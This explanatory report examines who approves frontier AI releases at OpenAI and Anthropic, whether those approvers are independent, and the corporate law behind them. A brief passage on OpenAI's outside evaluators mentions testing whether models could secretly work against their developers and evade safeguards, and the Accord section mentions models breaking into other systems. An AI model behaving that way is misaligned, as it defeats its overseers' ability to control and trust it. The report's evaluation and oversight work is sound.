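# Independence of Board and Committee Approvals of AI Releases and Safety Decisions

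## What makes an approval independent?

Before a company releases a powerful AI model, someone with authority has to agree to it. This may be a chief executive, a staff committee or a board of directors. An approval is the recorded decision that the release may go ahead, and the approver is whoever gives it.

Test results alone seldom determine whether to approve a decision. They show roughly what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but the approver must still judge whether the benefits of going ahead justify the remaining risk. Outsiders can learn something about the model from an approval only if it reflects that judgment. If the approver said yes to please the chief executive, or to get something else through in the same vote, the record still shows an approval, but outsiders can infer little from it about benefits and risks.

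Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a board of directors manages a corporation's business or directs those who do, and a board committee is one or more directors exercising powers the board has given them. Under the Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit specified in its charter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. So is OpenAI Group PBC, which makes ChatGPT and is controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation.

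### From test results to a yes or no

Public release is the most visible decision that needs approval, but developers also decide whether a training run may continue, whether their own staff may use a new model, and whether to change their safety framework. A safety framework is the developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it then requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that recur across these frameworks, including conditions for halting development, procedures for updating the framework, and schedules for testing during training and before and after deployment.

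Training is the newest of these matters. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration for now.

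OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, then internal deployment, then external deployment. Internal deployment carries its own risks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of that document, staff can by that stage give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* details how the company reaches a decision. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices meet Californian and European rules. The framework covers severe risks, including a model materially contributing to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. Staff first run evaluations as proxies for danger and use the results to judge whether the model has reached a new risk tier. Hacking, for example, has three tiers. In the second, a model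 can remove the bottlenecks that keep small organisations from scaling up their attacks. In the third, a model with tools can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

Staff then add safeguards and estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains. If it exceeds the acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If it falls within that level, the company may approve continued development, internal use and deployment, and it records why the risk is acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. OpenAI describes the finding on whether a model has crossed a threshold as a holistic judgment based on all the available evidence, and no step in the process uses a formula to turn scores into a decision.

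Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal staff group called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations. A board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees those decisions. OpenAI has given the committee authority to delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns.

Amendments to the *Frontier Governance Framework* follow a different process. Several senior officers and the Safety Advisory Group may propose them, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the board committee "for oversight", which leaves unclear whether the committee can reject them.

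An approver may be entirely free to refuse a release and still have little left to decide. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which evaluations staff run and which incidents they class as minor. According to the paper, these choices can make the release inevitable.

### The approver and the approval

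People usually call a director independent if she holds no job at the company, takes no money from its managers and is not married to one of them. In this section, an independent approver is someone without such ties, and an independent approval is one given because of the merits of the matter. The two often go together, but an independent approver can say yes for other reasons, and an approver with ties can still say yes on the merits.

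A well-known source in company law for the idea that independence is a property of the decision is the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984). Leo Fink, aged 75, owned 47% of a car-park company called Meyers. Its board agreed to employ him for $150,000 a year plus a share of profits, and to pay him consulting fees for life afterwards. It also lent him $225,000 without interest. Harry Lewis, a shareholder, sued, claiming that the directors had approved these terms only because Fink had personally selected every one of them.

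The court found Lewis's complaint insufficient because it gave no specific facts showing that the directors were beholden to Fink. It held that a director acts independently when he or she votes on "the corporate merits of the subject" rather than "extraneous considerations or influences". Directors may debate, compromise and rely on experts, provided that each brings his or her own informed judgment to the matter. Being chosen by a powerful shareholder does not by itself show that a director lacks independence, since that is how people ordinarily become directors.

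The judges were deciding whether Lewis could sue over a pay agreement without first asking the board to act. Their definition is a useful concept for AI releases, but it does not follow that a court would review a release this way. Delaware's statute on conflicts of interest starts from the person instead. It defines a "disinterested director" as one who is not a party to a transaction, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. A director's interest or relationship is material if one would reasonably expect it to impair the objectivity of the director's judgment. So even in this test of the person, ties matter because they make a decision on the merits less likely.

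An approver's mandate determines which considerations count as the merits of a decision. Directors of a public benefit corporation weigh the shareholders' financial interests alongside the public benefit and the interests of the people affected. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) describes a Delaware judgment that applied this to company sales. Under that judgment, directors of such a corporation have no duty to pursue the highest price to the exclusion of its public purpose. Income from a model is therefore a legitimate reason for such a board to release it, but a director's private gain from the release is not.

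### The removal test

An approval is generally independent if the approver would still have given it without any benefit from outside the matter. Such benefits include avoiding something unpleasant, such as dismissal or embarrassment, and the Delaware statute likewise counts avoiding a detriment as an interest. The same test applies to refusals. A director who blocks a safe model because of a grudge against its chief engineer has not decided on the merits.

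Suppose a public benefit corporation can release a model today or hold it for three months while engineers strengthen its safeguards against hacking. Releasing today would bring $60 million of benefit over those months, $35 million to users and $25 million to the company. But criminals might use the model for an attack that does $4 billion of damage. Two approvers accept these figures and disagree about how likely the attack is.

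One approver is an outside director with no shares, no friends in management and a seat that the chief executive cannot take from her. But she has told a newspaper that the model will be out this month, and avoiding a public correction matters as much to her as $30 million of benefit would. The other is an executive whose bonus depends on the release, and the bonus matters as much to him as $50 million of benefit would.

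| | Outside director | Executive |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of releasing today | $60 million | $60 million |
| Estimated chance of the attack | 2% | 1% |
| Expected harm | $80 million | $40 million |
| Balance on the merits | −$20 million | +$20 million |
| Pull of the private benefit | $30 million | $50 million |
| Balance with that pull | +$10 million | +$70 million |
| Vote | Yes | Yes |
| Vote without the private benefit | No | Yes |

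The director's approval fails the test and the executive's passes, even though she is independent and he is not independent at all.

However, the executive may pass only because of his bonus, which can influence how he reads the evidence as well as how he votes. Suppose that, with no bonus in prospect, he would have read the same reports and put the chance of harm at 1.6%. His expected harm would then have been $64 million and the balance −$4 million, so he would have voted no. The private benefit therefore has to be removed before the approver forms an estimate, because subtracting it afterward doesn't correct an estimate it has already influenced.

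The result also depends on what the approver is told to consider. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's structure, describes a rule under which safety and security decisions there consider only the mission. Under such a rule, the company's $25 million would not count, leaving $35 million of benefit against the executive's $40 million of expected harm, so his approval would not be justified.

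On one reading, the test is more lenient than the court's own wording. In *Aronson*, the judges wanted directors to decide "without regard for or succumbing to" improper influences, and an executive who thinks about his bonus has some regard for it even if it doesn't change his decision. The leniency makes sense because almost everyone who understands a model well enough to judge it stands to gain or lose from the decision, and a rule against any such motive would disqualify nearly all of them.

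The drawback is that a pass covers only one decision. The executive's bonus and his view of the merits favored the same choice this time, but they may not on the next model. This is the best argument for having independent approvers. An approver's freedom from ties doesn't prove anything about a particular approval, but it removes one recurring cause of wrong decisions over the long run. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it created its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect directors. Anthropic explained that public benefit status permits directors to weigh the public interest in a decision such as whether to deploy a model, but gives them no incentive to do so.

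### Why outsiders can rarely apply it

The removal test requires knowing what an approver would have done in circumstances that never arose. Approvers themselves may not know, and outsiders have far less evidence because motives are private and board minutes are normally confidential. The Delaware Code requires an officer to record the proceedings of directors' meetings, but the same provisions do not require the record to be published. They also allow a board or committee to act without meeting if every member consents in writing, in which case there may be no debate to record.

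Public benefit status gives outsiders little means of checking a board's decisions. Under the Delaware Code, a public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue to enforce the duty to balance. Members of the public cannot, even if they doubt that the board weighed a model's risks.

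Facts about approvals sometimes come out by accident. Not For Private Gain recounts that Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, disclosed under oath in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. But even full minutes would contain only the reasons that approvers chose to voice. The Supreme Court of Delaware acknowledged a version of this problem in a footnote, where it expected critics to object that directors share habits and loyalties that discourage independent discussion. The court did not deny this bias, but thought it was difficult to establish in a complaint, so it asked for specific facts about a particular board.

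### Independent and wrong

An approval can pass the removal test and still be a mistake. If the true chance of the attack in the example was 2%, the executive should have refused the release, even though he approved it on the merits as he saw them. If the chance was 1%, the director made the correct decision but for a bad reason.

The law deliberately leaves room for honest error, so a decision that survives a lawsuit may still have been a poor one. Under the business judgment rule, as *Aronson* states it, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they served the company. Directors are liable only for something like gross negligence. Under the statute on public benefit corporations, an informed and disinterested decision satisfies a director's duties unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

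Even an approver acting in good faith can underestimate an AI model's risk by taking test results at face value. OpenAI treats the capabilities that a single attempt draws out of a model as a lower bound on what people may later get from it. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore list independence as one of four things a person needs to stop a system, along with information, authority and time.

### Five ways to fail

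The most familiar failure of independence comes from ties, where the approver says yes because the people who want the release control her pay, her job or her seat. An approver may also apply the wrong standard and say yes because of a benefit that her charge excludes, such as the company's income under the mission-only rule. Even an approver without ties may see one-sided evidence, because managers who gain from a release can choose what she reads and may leave out material that would have changed her answer. When a release is bundled with other matters in one decision, an approver who would have refused it alone may accept it for the sake of the rest. Finally, an unrelated motive, such as the director's wish to avoid embarrassment, can decide the vote even when the approver has no ties, the evidence is fair and the release is the only item on the agenda.

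## Who approves a release, and who can stop it?

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive takes part in ordinary release decisions. Directors usually learn of these decisions and may be able to intervene, but neither company normally needs their approval first.

If a release needs a committee's consent, it waits until the committee votes, and the vote leaves a record. A committee that can only stop releases has to act before the model goes out. Suppose staff finish their tests on Monday, executives plan to release the model on Thursday, and the committee next meets in two weeks. If its consent is required, either the release waits or the committee meets early. If it can only stop the release, the model can go out on Thursday, and outsiders cannot tell whether the members supported the release or never looked at it.

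### OpenAI's staff recommend and its chief executive decides

OpenAI has divided the work in roughly the same way since December 2023, when it published a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework*. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), a Preparedness team would test models and write reports, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would review the reports, and leadership would make a decision, which the board could veto.

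That first version also had a fixed rule that OpenAI could release only models whose risk score, after accounting for safeguards, was "medium" or lower. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI dropped the lower levels of that scale. The test is now whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it.

Under the 2025 procedure, staff decide before testing which results would suggest that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, then compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG reads the report and can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

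If the model needs safeguards, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or recommend stricter conditions. Under the framework, the group should keep its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

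The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. He can also decide without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". But the SAG decides whether the framework covers a model in unclear cases, and a model that isn't covered may never reach the later steps.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the SAG. The change would prevent a chief executive from releasing a model against the advice of the staff who reviewed the evidence. But it wouldn't necessarily make approvals more independent, because leadership appoints the group's members. It would also make it harder to hold one person responsible for a bad decision.

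A smaller change would be to disclose when leadership goes against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI already commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, and employees can request a summary of the SAG's recommendations. However, the framework does not require the company to tell the public about these disagreements.

It is less clear who now prepares the case for the SAG. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework's instructions for the two reports do not name a team to write them, so OpenAI could reassign that work without amending the instructions.

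### How the Safety and Security Committee lost its executives

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024 as an advisory body. The committee had 90 days to evaluate the company's processes and safeguards before making recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior staff also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. Six of the nine original members therefore worked for OpenAI, and several of them ran the work the committee was reviewing.

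The SSC's own review led OpenAI to announce, in *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024), that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. The other named members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all outside directors who had served on the earlier version. The committee would no longer include Altman or the staff members.

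The new committee also had a clearer role in releases. Company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations for major models, and it would receive regular reports on current and future models and on monitoring after release. It had already reviewed the criteria and test results that OpenAI used to decide whether o1 was fit to launch.

OpenAI also promised a single safety and security framework with clearly defined launch criteria, which the SSC would approve. That would have given the SSC a vote on the rules, even if not on each release. The *Preparedness Framework* that followed seven months later gives the SSC no vote on amendments. The SAG recommends changes and leadership decides on them, as with releases.

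### Does a release need the committee's approval?

Neither OpenAI's September 2024 announcement nor its 2025 framework requires a committee vote before a release. In the announcement, OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay releases "along with the full board". Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand information from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

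The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to the Delaware attorney general's statement, the SSC can "oversee and review" technology development and stop the release of a new product (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The 2024 wording had left unclear whether the committee could delay a release without the rest of the board.

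Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, reads the terms similarly. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, he says they include the authority to require additional safeguards or even halt deployments.

His campaign, Not for Private Gain, uses a stronger phrase in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which says the OpenAI Foundation has "approval rights over safety and security decisions". This probably means that the Foundation's committee can block a release, not that every release needs its consent. The example the group gives is a power to halt a release, and OpenAI's published procedures describe oversight rather than consent. On this reading, a release does not by itself show that the committee agreed to it.

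The power to stop a release is still considerable, because it can affect decisions even when nobody uses it. Executives who expect the committee to stop a poorly supported release have a reason to strengthen their case before the briefing.

The restructuring also left OpenAI with two boards, one for the Foundation and one for the company. The *Preparedness Framework*, which predates this change, lets the board that the SSC belongs to reverse decisions. That board is now the Foundation's. Obsolete noted that the two boards had the same members at the time, except for Kolter, who served only on the Foundation's. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment to have, within a year, at least two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board, including the SSC's chair.

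The company's directors may also have to act on the committee's decisions. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025) extends the mission-only rule to how the company board handles safety issues, including in connection with the "actions and decisions" of SSC members. This wording suggests that the committee does more than advise.

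In the European Union, a third board is involved. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI provides its most capable models there through an Irish subsidiary, whose directors oversee severe risks for the purposes of EU rules. The framework does not mention a vote on individual releases. It refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for further detail on deployment decisions, so as of May 2026 the chief executive still made those decisions.

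### Reviews during training and internal use

In November 2026, OpenAI said that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Reviewers consider whether the protections as a whole are adequate for what the model can do and access. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring and on isolating the model from outside systems. As the model gains broader access, the company depends more on the model's tendency to behave as intended and on controls in the systems around it.

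OpenAI does not specify who carries out these reviews. It writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. This could mean that the SAG sees only some determinations, or it could be loose wording for a process that always includes the SAG when the stakes are high.

For public releases, the *Preparedness Framework* supports the second interpretation. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and the SAG receives a Capabilities Report on each one. The framework is less demanding at earlier stages. It covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier of capability, and it applies during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. A decision to continue training or begin internal use could therefore receive a safety review without reaching the SAG.

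The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. The 2025 version had anticipated an update before any model reached Critical, its highest level of danger. On 1 September, OpenAI placed its GPT-6 Astra model at that level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, still citing the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for its decision.

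### At Anthropic, two executives decide and the board hears afterwards

Anthropic builds its procedure around Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, requires one every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models and any internal models whose risks are significantly greater than those assessed in earlier reports. In it, Anthropic must say whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why.

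Anthropic's own experts draft the report. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the development or release plans that depend on it may proceed. After deciding, they must send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees elect a majority of the directors.

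The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) ordinarily have no vote on the report. But both must approve it when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little risk because other developers' models pose the same risk anyway.

Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the argument plays a major role. The RSO makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy and is one of the two executives whose approval would otherwise be enough. The RSO may therefore decide whether the board gets a vote.

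Another part of the policy handles a similar problem better. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can each decide that too much is missing. If marginal risk analysis worked the same way, the directors could insist on a vote even when the executives thought it unnecessary.

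OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not require a special board vote for the company to relax its requirements when another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

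Not every Anthropic release comes with a Risk Report. Between reports, the RSO's duties still include approving relevant development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, and it has 30 days to publish one for an internal model with significantly greater risks. The policy provides for the chief executive to approve Risk Reports and for the board to be notified of them, but it doesn't repeat those steps for the separate analyses.

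The next Risk Report must review whether earlier decisions to use such models internally still appear reasonable. This may improve later decisions, but it comes after staff have been using the model for weeks or months.

The LTBT can ask for an external review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the LTBT do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Under the usual procedure, the executives will already have approved the report by then. Anthropic hopes that external reviews will one day finish before the board and the LTBT consider a report, and it may eventually require this.

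The board has firmer control over the policy itself. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. Directors also receive quarterly updates on staff reports of possible policy violations. If a report concerns the RSO, at least one director must receive it. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures, but it does not assess whether the decisions were good.

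One change in version 3.0 of the policy (February 2026) made the executives' judgment more important. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risks of its models to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did. It now commits to delaying development if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In situations that the policy's commitments do not cover, it would "strongly consider" pausing. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore its earlier commitments on pausing, which would leave less discretion to whoever approves releases.

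What happens when a person or body does nothing shows how much its formal power amounts to:

| Approver or overseer | Formal role | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAG | Recommends | Leadership can decide without it |
| OpenAI's chief executive or designee | Decides on release | The model stays unreleased |
| OpenAI's SSC | Reviews decisions and can stop a release | The release goes ahead |
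| Anthropic's chief executive and RSO | Approve the Risk Report and resulting plans | The report and plans wait |
| Anthropic's board and LTBT, ordinary case | Receive the report after approval | The plans go ahead |
| Anthropic's board and LTBT, when marginal risk analysis plays a major role | Must both approve the report | The report waits |

A release is therefore good evidence that executives agreed to it, but weak evidence that directors did. Even when Anthropic's board must vote, it votes on a report that may cover many models.

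### What other developers put in writing

Most developers' published rules do not make clear who has the final say. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of its 780 assessments, one per company and criterion, includes a score, supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

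Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Governance, one of the four areas assessed, covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit and board oversight. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. The gap between those two scores was wider than in any other area, so many companies could improve considerably by copying rules a competitor had already published.

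Companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who could make or veto the final decision. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

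These results describe documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. A company could have a careful approval process that it has never published, or an impressive written one that its executives ignore. The scores also involve subjective judgment and measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A zero therefore means that outsiders have no written commitment to hold the company to, though people inside may still check releases.

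Some of the scores are also out of date. Since the assessment, Anthropic has introduced Risk Reports and the rule on marginal risk analysis, and OpenAI has published its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

California law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and handles specific legal requirements in separate documents. Its executives would break company policy if they approved a Risk Report without a required board vote, but it is uncertain whether they would also break the law.

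### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, but not Microsoft, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They accepted a common outline for overseeing their companies' most powerful models.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, each company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, and ensures the models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees the work, receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures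 the company deals with the problems they identify.

The Accord does not expressly give the committee a vote on releases. A company could probably satisfy the fourth layer with a committee that reads reports and presses executives to act, though one could argue that a committee cannot ensure that the company fixes a serious problem unless it can hold back the model in the meantime. The more certain benefit is that directors would hear from internal and external auditors as well as from the teams whose controls are being examined.

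The commitments are voluntary and create no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called them morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the agreement as deliberately light-touch, with a vague reference to possible future laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start".

OpenAI's SSC already resembles the committee in the fourth layer, and its power to stop a release goes further than the Accord requires. Anthropic's July policy predates the Accord and assigns oversight to the board as a whole.

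OpenAI has since acted on the third layer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that the company had signed agreements with the outside evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the Accord.

METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

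The evaluators may see unreleased models, source code, training data and internal discussions, depending on the assessment. ITPro does not mention any power to approve or block a release. Their findings could still give the SSC grounds to stop one if the committee receives them before the model is released.

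## Do the approvers depend on the people they check?

Directors who can stop a release may hesitate to do so if they know the company's executives well or rely on them for income or board seats. Executives who approve releases also have ties that may affect their decisions, and the value of their shares is the easiest to measure.

### What the executives stand to gain

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company sold them at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Outsiders can now estimate what its executives would gain or lose if its value changed.

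Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is one of the two people who approve Anthropic's Risk Reports. Financial Express gives his holding as 245,259,100 shares, a figure from the amended prospectus. That total includes stock options and shares he votes under proxies, so he may own considerably fewer outright. That many shares would be worth $23.8 billion at the first day's closing price of about $97.17, reported in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

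Amodei and his six co-founders have promised to give away most of their stakes. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, puts the pledge at 80% of their wealth, while *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, puts it at 80% of their personal Anthropic equity. If the whole $23.8 billion belonged to Amodei and he gave away 80%, he would keep about $4.8 billion. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 1%, his holding would lose $238 million, about $48 million of it from the part he keeps and $190 million from his gifts.

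The pledge therefore makes his private interest in a release much smaller, though $48 million is still a lot of money. He may also care about the causes the other 80% would support. That motive is generous but has no bearing on whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

Shares can also make an executive more careful, because a catastrophe could destroy the company. However, the executive can lose at most the value of those shares, and an attack using the model could cause far greater losses for other people.

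The other approver is the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The first two RSOs, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are co-founders, and the prospectus lists more than 240 million shares for each. Staff have smaller stakes, but The Paypers expects the listing to create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former employees. These millionaires probably include some of the experts who draft Risk Reports and the colleagues who check them.

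Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company, but the directors they elect may have one. When Anthropic announced the trust, it pointed out that companies often pay directors in shares.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the board of a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, so its members don't answer to shareholders. But the Foundation itself held about 26% of the company after the restructuring of October 2025, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. Even a committee member with no personal stake therefore helps to run a charity whose wealth rises and falls with the company's value.

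### How Anthropic's trustees get their seats

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. It has places for five trustees and holds a single Class T share, which gives it no claim on profits but lets it elect and remove directors. At first it could fill one of five board seats. That fraction grew as time passed and Anthropic raised more money.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, explain its rules in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust is a "purpose trust", which means the trustees manage it to achieve a goal rather than to benefit particular people. That goal is the same as the company's. The trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of those it affects, so their job is not to put safety above everything else.

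Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the sitting trustees have elected new ones. They must consult the directors and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and consider their views, but they don't have to follow them. Each term lasts one year, so a trustee who wants to stay needs the support of the other trustees but doesn't need Amodei's.

Under these rules, the company's influence over the trust's membership should weaken as the people it picked leave. By October 2026 only one of the original five trustees remained, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.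 Stubbs filled one of two vacancies, leaving one seat empty four weeks before the listing.

The public has no way to make the trustees do their job. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. These parties have the most to lose from an expensive decision in favour of safety, but their right to enforce the agreement is much narrower than a right to tell the trustees how to vote.

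### Could stockholders overrule the trust?

Anthropic acknowledged from the start that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In 2024, critics objected that Anthropic had not published the size of that supermajority or the trust agreement. They argued that stockholders might never need to use this power, because trustees who knew about it would avoid doing anything investors strongly disliked, such as pausing development for a long time.

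Anthropic defended the power as a failsafe because the trust was an experiment and the company wanted a way to correct it if the design turned out badly. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, added in 2024 that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so they could not take part in such a vote. According to Time, the two companies had invested about $6 billion in Anthropic in total. Israel's answer dealt with the most obvious source of pressure, but outsiders still didn't know who held the votes or how many were needed to use the power.

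In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, see the same power as a strength. They object to letting self-appointed guardians decide how much of investors' profit to give up. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

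In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Counter-boycotts and lawsuits followed, and state pension funds sold almost $1 billion of Unilever investments (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). In 2022, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights.

Fried told Gioino that trustees who know investors can remove them "can't go too far". The critics of 2024 expected the same effect but disagree with Fried about whether it is good. The threat of removal protects investors and users if the trustees would otherwise block safe and useful models, but it protects profits and endangers the public if they would block only dangerous ones.

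### What the share offering changed

The prospectus describes five classes of shares. Investors on the stock exchange hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The co-founders control a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC, and that share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Class N, mainly for business partners, has no general voting rights, and Class E gives employees votes on a few matters. The trust's Class T share elects its own directors and generally doesn't vote on anything else.

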